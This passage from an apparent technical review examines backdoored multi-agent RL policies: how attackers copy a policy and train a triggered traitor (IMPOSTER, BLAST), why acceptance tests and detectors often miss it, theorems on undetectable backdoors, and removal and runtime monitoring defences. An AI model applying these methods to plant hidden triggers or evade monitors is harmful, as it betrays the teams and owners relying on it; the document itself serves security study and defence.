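Security researchers call this kind of copying *model extraction*. *BarkBeetle* (2025), an attack on decision trees, distinguishes three goals. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same or nearly the same output as the original for any input. A high-fidelity copy closely replicates the original. A task-accuracy copy only has to do the job as well. For a policy, task accuracy means earning the same return, which is the loosest meaning of "identical" behavior. Research on extracting reinforcement-learning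 policies is still limited, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Learning by imitation

The simplest method is *behavioral cloning*. The attacker records what the clean policy observes and does, then trains a network to predict the action from the observation. However, small errors build up. If a cloned disc pushes right for one step too many, it ends up slightly off every path in the recordings. It has no example of what to do there, so it is more likely to choose another wrong action and drift further away.

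IMPOSTER builds on a method that gives the learner a reason to come back. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning), start from Q-learning, in which a network Q(s, a) estimates the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. They make three changes:

1. They fill the learner's memory with the expert's recorded steps and give each step a reward of 1.
2. They let the learner practise in the environment and give each of its own steps a reward of 0, whatever it achieves.
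3. They draw half of each training batch from the expert's steps and half from the learner's.

Training then minimises

δ²(expert's steps, 1) + λ × δ²(learner's steps, 0)

where δ²(D, r) is the average of [Q(s, a) − (r + γ × V(s′))]² over the steps in D. Here s′ is the next state, λ sets the weight of the learner's own steps, and V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′) is a smoothed maximum over the actions available next. The V term draws the learner back. An action that leads from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one earns nothing itself, but the familiar state has a high value, so the estimate for that action rises. The method never needs the task's real reward, which suits an attacker who doesn't know it.

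In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues started the car sideways across the track, a position that did not appear in the recordings. SQIL averaged 375 points, the expert 480 and behavioral cloning −45. From the usual starting position, all three scored about 700. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar start, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time, but only 12% when it could not learn from its own practice. Access to a simulator for practice therefore matters greatly to an attacker who imitates a policy this way.

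SQIL also rewards the same action inconsistently. As the learner improves, it increasingly gets 0 for actions that earn 1 in the expert's recordings. The equal split keeps the effective reward for imitation from falling below a half (at the default λ = 1), and Reddy and colleagues found no harm if they stopped training once the error stopped falling. They haven't proved that SQIL visits the same states as the expert, even with unlimited recordings.

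### How IMPOSTER trains its traitor

Chang combines SQIL with R2D2, a Q-learning algorithm whose recurrent network can remember a trigger after it has passed. Training mixes clean and poisoned episodes, which gives four kinds of experience, depending on who plays and whether the trigger has appeared:

| Who plays | Reward per step in a clean episode | Reward per step after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
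| The whole clean team | 1 | −1 |
| The learner with clean teammates | 0 | A score d for how far the teammates' observations have moved |

In a poisoned episode, the steps before the trigger get the same rewards as in a clean one. The −1 reward reverses SQIL's usual effect, so the network learns that the clean policy's actions are bad once the trigger has appeared. Chang reasons that normal actions rarely sabotage a team.

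To compute d, the program makes one copy of the simulator per episode. In the original the learner plays on after the trigger, and in the copy, called the reference environment, a clean agent takes its place. At every later step the program puts the clean teammates' observations into one long list, y in the original and y′ in the reference. With the similarity terms simplified, the score is

d = −α × exp[2(c − 1)] − α × exp[−2e]

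where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways), and e = ‖y′ − y‖ / (‖y‖ + ‖y′‖) is their relative difference, from 0 to 1. Chang doesn't give the value of the constant α. The score is always negative. It is −2α when the traitor has changed nothing and about −0.15α when the lists are exact opposites, so the traitor learns to shrink a penalty.

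BLAST restores a saved state at every step and looks only one step ahead. Copying once per episode takes less compute and also captures effects that take many steps to appear. Chen and colleagues had complained that one-step comparisons miss these effects. However, two runs that have diverged often stay different, so one early shove can keep improving the score for the rest of the episode, even if the traitor's later actions are harmless.

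The score also measures change instead of harm. Each disc observes its teammates' positions, so the traitor changes y by being in a different position, even if the other two discs behave exactly as before. BLAST's deviation term has the same weakness.

This takes a lot of queries in a black-box attack. After the trigger, the attacker needs actions from two clean agents in the original and three in the reference, which means five queries per step. Chang doesn't report the total. If the closed policy has memory, the attacker also needs a separate session for each agent and has to replay the episode so far to bring the memory of the agents in the reference up to date.

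### What the test on Simple Spread found

Chang's main result for the QMIX team uses a poisoning rate of 3% and a trigger of four steps with all-zero observations. Each reported result is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Third disc | Average return | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | −117.90 | – |
| Plain imitation, no backdoor | −124.53 | −6.63 |
| Traitor, no trigger | −126.02 | −1.49 |
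| Traitor, triggered | −143.07 | −17.05 |

When the trigger is absent, the team performs 8.1 points worse with the traitor. More than four-fifths of that drop comes from imperfect copying, and adding the backdoor has almost no effect.

The damage is harder to judge. A loss of 17 points is clearly worse than normal play, but this study, like BLAST, doesn't compare the triggered traitor with an idle agent, so the traitor might do no more harm than a teammate that does nothing.

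The table also doesn't show whether the effect is sabotage or temporary blindness, because no clean disc was tested on the same blank observations. The results for other trigger lengths, all at a 3% poisoning rate, help distinguish the two.

| Trigger length | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −129.36 | −144.26 | 14.90 |
| 2 steps | −127.72 | −144.64 | 16.92 |
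| 3 steps | −130.10 | −142.09 | 11.99 |
| 4 steps | −126.02 | −143.07 | 17.05 |
| 5 steps | −127.49 | −141.07 | 13.58 |

Five blank steps do no more damage than one, which suggests that blindness isn't the main cause. A clean disc that missed a single reading would hardly lower its team's score by 15 points, so most of the drop is probably sabotage that the network learned. Running a clean disc with the same blanks would settle the question and take very little work.

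Chang describes four steps as the best trigger length, both when the trigger appears and when it doesn't. That length gives the best disguise and, by a small margin, the largest fall in returns, but triggers of one and two steps left the team with lower returns.

The special score d seems to contribute little. When Chang replaced it with 0, the triggered team averaged −141.55 instead of −143.07, and the return without the trigger barely changed (−126.15 and −126.02). Chang concludes that d improves both the disguise and the sabotage. But d added only 1.5 points of damage, while single episodes vary by about 19 points, and changing the trigger length shifted the triggered return by up to 3.6 points with no clear pattern. Differences between training runs could easily account for 1.5 points. If so, nearly all of the effect comes from the −1 for normal play, and an attacker could leave out the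 reference environment and most of the extra queries.

Chang chose the final network by keeping the version with the highest return during training. This doesn't fit the scenario, because a return is a sum of rewards and the attacker isn't supposed to know the reward function. A real attacker would have to guess how the owner scores the team, or use something she can measure, such as how often the copy agrees with the clean policy.

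All of this rests on one small study of a single task. Chang did the study for AIS3, a Taiwanese security training programme, and published it on a blog in July 2025 without peer review.

### How close a copy can get

An attacker could probably do better than Chang's loss of 6.6 points. SQIL is designed for a learner that can't query the expert, but Chang's attacker can. DAgger, an older method, lets the learner play and then queries the expert for what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. This gives the learner the right answer where it went wrong, which stops much of the drift. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that DAgger is widely used, but Chang didn't try it.

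Simchowitz and colleagues study the harder case, in which the learner has only recordings. If the expert picks from a list of actions, as the discs do, the harm from copying errors grows at most as a power of the episode's length, and a suitable training objective can sometimes prevent this growth. If the actions are continuous, such as the force on a motor, then for some simple and stable systems any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

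The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings. A copy that imitates the expert well in both will destabilise one of them, and small errors then compound. The argument fails if the learner knows how the system responds to its actions, as Chang's attacker does. An owner of real robots therefore can't rely on the theorem if the attacker has a good simulator of them. Even without a simulator, an attacker can improve the copy by having it commit to several actions at a time, which helped in the paper's experiments.

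*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) assumes the attacker has no simulator and can only query the policy. The attacker doesn't know which observations occur in practice, so the method keeps adjusting its queries towards those the original policy would meet. Chang suggests using this method to attack teams whose environment is secret.

A policy may also be harder to copy if the attacker doesn't know how the owner trained it. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), a copy of a pole-balancing policy reached the original's full reward when the attacker used the same family of training algorithms, but it never did when the original was trained with ACER and the attacker used PPO. Chang's copy may have been easier to make because QMIX and R2D2 both learn by estimating the value of actions.

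Under good conditions, a policy can be copied with almost no loss in performance. The attacker in *BackdooRL* owns the policies she copies and can record as many games as she likes. The table compares her finished victim's win rate when nobody triggered the backdoor with a normal agent's win rate.

| Game | Normal agent | Victim, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 51.0% | 49.9% |
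| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.4% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% |

The gap in Sumo is too large to be chance over 1,000 games. The attacker could not have predicted it from the first three results, so she has to test each copy on its own task.

Some attacks can use a much rougher copy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes, for comparison, an attacker who trains a copy of a team's policy on 5,000 steps of play and uses it to work out which small changes to an agent's observations will steer the agent away from its best action. This copy never has to join the team or pass as one of its members, whereas a hidden traitor must do both until its trigger appears.

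### Copying rules exactly

The rule-based case that Chang proposed is still untested. Rules may well be easier to copy than a neural network, because the output of a short set of rules changes at only a few points.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show that an attacker can copy some rule-like models perfectly. They study decision trees, which reach an answer by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. Their attacker may ask for the output at any point, and also for the nearest input that would change the output. Some commercial services answer questions of this second kind to explain their decisions to customers. The attack proceeds as follows:

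1. Take a box of possible inputs, at first all of them, and ask for the output at its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest point inside the box that has a different output.
3. If there is one, its position reveals a threshold. Split the box there and repeat with each part.
4. If there is none, the whole box has a single output and needs no more queries.

In the paper's example, the inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. The centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest point with a different output is (0.5, 0.4), so the second input must have a threshold at 0.4. The next query finds a threshold at 0.7 on the first input. When no boxes are left, the copy matches the original everywhere.

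The number of queries needed to copy a rule-based policy depends mainly on how many inputs its rules use. With n thresholds spread evenly over m inputs, the worst case takes 2(1 + n/m)^m − 1 queries. At five thresholds per input, that is 2,591 queries for four inputs and about 121 million for ten.

Chang's attacker can't ask for the nearest input that changes the policy's action. But if she finds two observations that produce different actions, she can locate a threshold between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Twenty tests narrow its location to a millionth of the original gap. She still can't rule out exceptions within a region. She could miss a rule such as "Stop if the battery is below 3%" because none of her queries included a battery that low. The owner has the same problem when looking for a backdoor, but it matters less to the attacker because a test that never reaches the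 rare case won't expose her mistake.

These trees also handle some kinds of agents' rules poorly. For example, "Go to the nearest landmark unless a teammate is nearer to it" compares distances, so a tree could only approximate it with many small steps. A person who guesses the form of the rule might need only a few queries to confirm it.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, automate that kind of guessing. Their system, ROTE, asks a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain what an agent has done, and then weighs them by

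p(program | record) ∝ p(program) × p(a₁ | o₁, program) × … × p(aₜ | oₜ, program)

Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts, where ε is small, and splits the remaining ε among the other actions. A program that predicts many wrong actions soon has almost no weight.

ROTE was tested on ten handwritten agents in a grid world. One patrolled the walls clockwise, one walked in an L shape and back to its starting point, and another carried green blocks to a corner. Given 20 steps of an agent's behavior, ROTE predicted the next ten. Its best version was right 52% of the time, compared with 34% for a language model that predicted the actions directly and about 17% for random guessing among the six actions. People did not do significantly better than ROTE.

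A copy that is right half the time wouldn't pass for the original, but ROTE was working under hard conditions. It had one short recording, couldn't query the policy, and used small language models of 8 and 16 billion parameters. Chang's attacker could test each candidate program on thousands of situations she chose and discard any whose output differed from the real policy's. If she found one that always matched, she would have readable code to put in place of the original rules. Nobody appears to have tried this against a team.

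### A neural network in place of readable rules

IMPOSTER's traitor is a neural network. If the owner's policy is a page of rules, anyone who opens the file after the swap will find thousands of numbers instead, however well the network imitates the rules.

*BackdooRL*, by contrast, assumes that the user can spot an odd program structure but can't find a backdoor in a network's weights. The explicit backdoor branch in the attacker's hard-coded agent would be easy to find, so she delivers a network that imitates the agent instead. This hides the backdoor only if the user expected a network.

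To fool a user who expects a rule-based policy, the attacker would have to write the sabotage as another rule. A one-step trigger needs only one extra condition, which she could present as a safety stop or a fix for an unusual case. A trigger that requires a sequence of moves is harder to disguise, because the program has to track how much of the sequence it has seen. Whether a reviewer would notice presumably depends on how many rules there are and how well they understand each one.

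An attacker who can overwrite a policy file can usually copy it too, so she may not need to imitate it. She can keep the original and add a small program that passes it every observation, returns its answers, and takes over only when the trigger appears. Until then, the result behaves exactly like the clean policy, without the 6.6 points that Chang lost through imitation. But the extra program is the kind of odd structure that, according to *BackdooRL*, a user is likely to notice.

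Imitation is more useful to an attacker who never obtains the policy file. Suppose a vendor runs the clean policy on its own server, and a participant in a joint team promises to use it but connects her own imitation instead. The other parties have no file to inspect and can judge her agent only by its behavior, so whether the substitution works depends on how accurate the imitation is.

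## Can the user find the backdoor before deployment?

The obvious check on a new policy is an acceptance test, in which the user runs the team for some episodes and sees how well it does. A user who still has the clean policy can run the team with each policy and compare the average returns. The comparison takes more episodes when the gap between the averages is small or when returns vary a lot between episodes.

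### How many episodes an acceptance test needs

Suppose the user wants a test at the 5% level with 80% power. Two equally good policies would then cause a false alarm one time in 20, and the test would catch a real gap four times out of five. The number of episodes needed with each policy is about

n = 7.84 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two average returns, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations between episodes, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For winning rates, a game counts as 1 or 0, so a team that wins a share p of its games has a variance of p × (1 − p).

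The last column below comes from putting figures from Chang and from Fang and colleagues into this formula. Neither paper includes the calculation. The first row assumes Chang's plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between episodes, which Chang doesn't confirm.

| Attack | Clean policy | Dormant traitor | Episodes with each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPOSTER, 3% poisoning rate, five-step trigger | −117.90 ± 12.96 | −127.49 ± 16.35 | About 37 |
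| BLAST on 8m, MAPPO | 97.5% wins | 91.6% wins | About 230 |
| BLAST on 8m, VDN | 95.6% wins | 93.7% wins | About 2,200 |

The 1,100 games mentioned earlier for the VDN team would give the user only a 50% chance of noticing the gap. Simulated games run fast enough for the longer test of 4,400 games, but a team of real robots that needs ten minutes per trial would take over 700 hours to complete it. Starting both policies from the same positions would help, because an easy or hard start would then affect both. If the paired returns had a correlation of 0.5, the IMPOSTER test would need about 19 pairs.

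A gap shows that somebody changed the policy, not that the new one has a backdoor. Chang's plain imitation, which has no backdoor, would fail the same test after about 74 episodes. Telling the traitor from that imitation would take about 460 episodes with each, and the user would need to have the imitation. An honest contractor could also produce a gap by retraining the policy or using a newer simulator.

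A user who outsourced the training often has no clean policy to compare against and can only set a minimum standard. In BLAST's StarCraft experiments, the nine teams with a dormant traitor won between 90.8% and 95.5% of their games, so all of them would have passed a test that required 90%. Some users can't run a proper test because they lack simulators or computing power, which may be why they hired a contractor.

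A test would probably have to be very long to set off the trigger by accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens in a share q of episodes, the user needs about 3/q episodes. By a crude estimate, BLAST's trigger occurs by chance in one game out of 17,000, so the user would need about 51,000 games. The VDN team on 8m would lose around 3,200 of those for ordinary reasons, and the user would have to notice that one of the defeats was different.

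### What detectors look for and what they need

Researchers have built detectors that look for the trigger, or for signs of it inside the network. *ServeGuard* (2026), a paper on verifying released model weights, notes that such detectors depend on a reference, such as known behavior, training data or a collection of other models. The table covers six methods. The entries for BIRD and SHINE follow the comparison of defences in *Plan2Cleanse*, and *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the method of the same name.

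| Method | What it looks for | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Two separate groups in the network's internal activity | The weights, and samples that include the trigger |
| Spectral signatures | Samples that cause unusual internal activity | The same |
| BIRD | A disturbance of the observation that makes the reward drop sharply | The weights, the environment and clean data |
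| SHINE | The trigger itself, which it tries to reconstruct | The weights and the environment, which may be poisoned |
| PolicyCleanse | Moves by an opponent that make the agent fail | The environment and its rewards; the weights only to remove the backdoor |
| Plan2Cleanse | The same | A simulator and its rewards |

*BehaviorGuard* does its checking while the team is running, so it can't help a user decide whether to deploy the policy.

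### Looking inside the network

Activation clustering and spectral signatures come from work on image classifiers. Both assume that a network internally processes triggered inputs differently from clean ones, even when the output is the same. The user feeds in many samples, records the activity of the last layer before the output, and groups the samples by output. Activation clustering then splits each group into two clusters with similar activity, in the hope that one will contain the triggered samples. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activity varies most and gives a high score to samples that lie far out along it.

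Fang and colleagues tried both methods on a BLAST agent from a VDN team on the map 8m. They collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 triggered ones, and sorted them into six sets, one for attacking and five for different kinds of movement. Neither method separated the triggered samples from the clean ones. The clusters mixed the two, and the outlier scores of triggered samples were distributed much like those of clean samples. They show these results in plots and give no error rates.

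The test favored the detectors by giving them 950 triggered samples, which a user inspecting a delivered policy couldn't collect without knowing the trigger. But the test was also weak, because it covered a single team and researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to make a detector work as well as possible.

BIRD doesn't need triggered samples because it generates a "pseudo-trigger", a disturbance of the observation meant to have the same effect as the real trigger. It then runs the policy with and without the disturbance. BIRD flags the policy if the disturbance causes a drop in reward greater than the largest drop without it plus the standard deviation.

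Fang and colleagues ran BIRD on all nine combinations of three maps and three learning algorithms. It flagged two, VDN on 3m and MAPPO on 2s3z. They attribute the failures of all three detectors to the delay between the trigger and the sabotage. They don't report BIRD's results on clean teams, so it isn't known whether its detection rate of two in nine is higher than its false-alarm rate.

BIRD did much better against the patch triggers used in Atari games. Plan2Cleanse tested it on a backdoored Pong agent that scored 1.000 normally and 0.033 when the patch appeared. After BIRD retrained the agent to remove the backdoor, it scored 0.960 with the patch. In Breakout, the score with the patch rose from 16.25 to 19.90, but the agent's normal score fell about 13%, from 22.93 to 19.90. A user would have to accept that loss without knowing whether the agent needed the repair.

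They also tried to include SHINE in this comparison. They used its official code and exchanged several emails with its first author, but couldn't reach the performance its paper reports. Some detail of the set-up may explain the gap, but a user still shouldn't rely on SHINE's published results without testing it first.

### Searching for the trigger by playing against the agent

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent whose only aim is to make the suspect agent fail. Guo and colleagues designed it for backdoors of the kind in *BackdooRL*, where an opponent's moves are the trigger. The search has two phases:

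1. *Performing.* The opponent acts for a set number of steps (40 against four-legged robots, 10 against humanoids). At each step it earns the negative of the suspect's reward.
2. *Observing.* The opponent stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. If the suspect does abnormally badly, the opponent earns a large bonus, and otherwise it pays a large penalty.

The observing phase is there because a triggered agent doesn't fail at once. In the experiments, its total reward clearly differed from a normal agent's only after about 40 steps.

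For humanoids, "abnormally badly" means falling over. For four-legged robots, the program first plays 500 games in which the opponent does nothing, and records the suspect's losses, meaning the negative of its total reward. It then counts a loss as abnormal if it is at least

T = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a loss from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the threshold is about four standard deviations above a typical loss.

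Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored agents and 50 benign ones in each game. They repeated the search from many random starting conditions and called an agent infected if any search succeeded. By that rule, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly. Because each game had only 50 benign agents, the true false-alarm rate in a game could still be as high as 6%.

A single search is much less reliable. The paper reports success rates of at least 11.6% per starting condition for four-legged robots and at least 36.6% for humanoids, but also reports that three starting conditions were enough to catch every backdoor. With an 11.6% success rate, at least one of three independent searches would succeed about 31% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 25 searches. The better result presumably comes from agents whose backdoors were easier to find. Searches had usually found something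 after about two and a half hours on a graphics card that was already several years old.

*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, the method that chess and Go programs use to look ahead. Each branch is a sequence of moves by the opponent, scored by how much it lowers the suspect's reward. The search adds some moves at random and chooses others close to the most damaging move found so far. It needs only a simulator and the suspect's responses, so it also works on a policy that the vendor keeps on its own server.

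The table shows the share of starting conditions from which each search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile-phone network, in which the suspect policy controls base stations.

| Test | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
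| Phone network, backdoor activates almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor activates fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor rarely activates | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse is clearly better than PolicyCleanse when the backdoor is unreliable, which is also when ordinary testing is least likely to reveal it. It found no backdoors in benign agents. The result for the four-legged agent is less impressive than it looks, because random movements triggered that backdoor more than half the time. The PolicyCleanse results come from tests run for the Plan2Cleanse paper, which notes that the original PolicyCleanse paper reached about 80% on the humanoid game with three times as many episodes.

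These searches can be useful even if the moves they find don't match the attacker's trigger. In some games, the sequences that Guo and colleagues found looked quite different from the real triggers but did similar damage. A user has good reason to reject an agent that collapses when an opponent makes certain moves, whether or not somebody planted the weakness.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Plan2Cleanse acknowledges that it can't explore every sequence and may miss rare triggers. Guo and colleagues concede that an attacker who adapts to PolicyCleanse can weaken it, but they argue that adapting makes the backdoor less effective and less stealthy.

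Neither method has been tried on a cooperative team. To look for a BLAST trigger, the program would have to steer an enemy unit near the suspect agent and measure the team's reward. By the earlier rough estimate, the trigger on 8m is one of about 4 million combinations of starting place and moves. Trying each one and then watching for 20 steps would take about 100 million simulated steps. That is a lot of computation but possible, provided the user has guessed the kind of trigger. If the trigger were a distance between teammates or the moves of two enemies at once, the search would fail.

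### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. The results concern classifiers, which take one input and return one label. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets her slightly change any input so that the classifier returns the label she wants. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program without the key can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the size of the problem.

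One construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and it changes the output when the signature is valid. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier that approves or rejects loans, and the seller hides signatures in the last digits of the amounts that customers request. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nearly all cryptography depends on the same assumption.

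Under that assumption, the attacker can put such a backdoor in any classifier, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This holds even if the user can read the weights. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check itself, so someone who examines the network might recognize it.

A separate construction hides the backdoor from users who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but it applies only to a narrow class of networks. The main example has one hidden layer and computes

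h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ × cos[2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)] )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure with the same data, but draws the gᵢ so that they share a hidden pattern. For a secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so the classifier's answer. Detecting the pattern without knowing k is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

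These theorems rule out a universal detector, but they don't show that every backdoor is hard to find, and they don't cover the published attacks on teams. BLAST's trigger is one of about 4 million possibilities, or 22 bits, whereas practical signatures have hundreds of bits. A user who knew the form of BLAST's trigger could find it by trying every possibility, a kind of search that cryptography is designed to prevent.

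### Do the theorems apply to policies?

The signature result should extend to policies that act over time, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't prove this. A deterministic policy is a function from histories to actions, and an episode is a series of queries to that function. If nobody can find a history on which the traitor and the clean policy act differently, no feasible number of test episodes will reveal a difference, whatever the teammates do.

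In practice, the attacker would have to get a valid signature into the traitor's observations. An attacker who can alter the pixel values in a camera image could do this, but one who can only steer an enemy soldier would struggle, because the signature is hundreds of bits long. The signature check also adds parts to the network, and BLAST's attacker can't change the network's structure.

The result for users who can see the weights doesn't extend so easily to BLAST's policies. These have several layers, one of them recurrent, and reinforcement learning adjusts all of them. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents, draws on the 2022 work but argues that constructions for classifiers can't be reused directly for agents that reason and act over several steps. This engineering judgement doesn't prove that an undetectable backdoor in an agent is impossible.

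In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to networks with many layers. Their guarantee is statistical, so even a user with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell the backdoored networks from honest ones. They also describe a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction that they say Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Even without the key, anyone can efficiently find changes to the input that are at least as effective as the attacker's, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives the attacker no special power.

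The 2026 theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- In the remaining layers, a small change never has a very large effect, and a large change never has a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image.

The honest and backdoored networks then differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is strong only if the first layer compresses its input a lot. A camera image might be large enough, but the StarCraft agents in BLAST receive short lists of numbers, which their first layer turns into 64 numbers.

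The backdoor is also a different kind. It gives the attacker a vector z that she can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. In a policy, that might make an agent ignore an obstacle that has just appeared, but it wouldn't let her order the agent to lead its teammates into a trap. Bogdanov and colleagues don't consider agents or recurrent networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

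A user may not need to know whether a policy has a backdoor if there is a treatment that removes any backdoor and leaves a clean policy mostly unchanged. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already found that further training can fail completely as a treatment, because an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged. With SCAB, which has no such protection, further training worked, but slowly. The 2022 paper also suggested adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. This blocks triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. The 2024 paper rejects noise as a defence against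 deliberate backdoors, since an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the inputs near her target.

The contractor could also prove mathematically that they ran the agreed training program. The user has to supply the random numbers or otherwise be assured that they are genuine, because those are all the attacker tampers with in the cosine construction. The same precaution would defeat the 2026 construction, which differs from honest training only in how it draws the first layer. Such proofs take the contractor far more work than the training itself. They are also designed for a user who knows exactly how to train the policy and only rents the computers, so they don't help a user who hired the contractor for expertise.

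Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take their method from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To work out x + y safely, the user picks a random number u and does the following:

1. Ask P for x + u.
2. Ask P for y − u.
3. Ask P to add the two answers, which gives x + y because u cancels out.
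4. Repeat with new values of u and take the most common result.

Each question looks random, so P is wrong on any one of them about 15% of the time, even if P always gets x + y itself wrong. At most 45% of rounds include a wrong answer among the three, so the correct result should win the vote after enough rounds, without the user ever looking for the faulty inputs.

The paper extends this idea to machine-learning models and proves that it works for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model can be as malicious as the attacker likes, as long as it is accurate on average, and the user doesn't have to see its weights. But the user has to know that the task is one of these kinds, and the researchers show that no method of this type can work for every task.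 They describe their results as preliminary.

The decision-tree case is the closest to a rule-based policy, so the proof might cover a single decision by a very simple agent. For learned team policies, nobody knows whether the right actions follow such a pattern. The user would also need random observations that resemble normal play. For a recurrent policy, they would need whole histories, which are much harder to produce. Even small errors in the repaired policy would change what the agent and its teammates observe later in the episode.

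Research since 2024 hasn't settled how widely removal can work. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) treat the problem as a game between attacker and defender, and prove that the defender can win in some cases but not in others. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 attack on image classifiers whose backdoors survived several treatments in experiments. *ServeGuard* cites the undetectability theorems as a reason to stop relying on detection. It proposes that publishers instead prove a property of the weights that limits what a hidden channel can carry past a publicly declared monitor. None of this work is about cooperating agents.

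Provable Defense, a 2022 method for reinforcement learning, filters each observation before the agent sees it. The filter keeps only the directions in which observations vary during normal play, which removes most of a trigger patch without anyone having to identify it. In the Plan2Cleanse tests, it needed 12,000 steps of clean play and raised the backdoored Pong agent's score with the patch from 0.033 to 0.973. In Breakout, the score with the patch rose from 16.25 to 21.46, and the normal score fell only from 22.93 to 21.46. But Plan2Cleanse lists the method as a defence only against altered observations, not against triggers that consist of another agent's moves. BLAST's trigger, an enemy soldier pacing up and down, is part of normal play, so the filter would probably let it through.

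## Can the team detect or withstand the traitor while it runs?

A user who can't find the backdoor before deployment can still watch the agents as they work and step in when one behaves oddly, which requires knowing what normal behavior looks like. The user can also train the team to cope with a member that turns against it, but has to guess what a traitor might do.

### Scoring behavior against clean runs

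*BehaviorGuard* compares the probabilities a policy gives to its actions with those usual in clean runs. For each action k, the user first records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of its probability over many clean runs. The drift score at step t is then

BDSₜ = ½ × Σ [(pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε)]²

where pₜ,ₖ is the probability the policy now gives to action k, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the sum runs over all actions.

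For example, an agent might only be able to go left or right. In clean runs, its probability of going left averages 0.7 and its probability of going right averages 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both are one standard deviation from their averages, and the score is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, both are four standard deviations from their averages, and the score is ½ × (4² + 4²) = 16.

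The program combines two figures to evaluate a whole run. For example, a run might have 80 normal steps that score 1 on average and 20 sabotage steps that score 16.

1. It averages the drift scores, which gives 4.
2. It computes the *tail statistic*, the share of steps with rare scores. The program estimates from clean runs how common each score is, and sets the cut-off so that 5% of clean steps count as rare. About 4 of the 80 normal steps and all 20 steps of sabotage would count, so the statistic is 0.24 instead of the usual 0.05.
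3. It measures how many standard deviations each figure lies above its clean average, adds the two results and divides by √2. If clean runs vary by 0.5 in their average score and 0.02 in their tail statistic, the results are 6 and 9.5, and the combined score is about 11.

The program flags the run if the combined score is above the 95th percentile of clean runs, which would be around 2 here. With this threshold, about one clean run in 20 sets off a false alarm.

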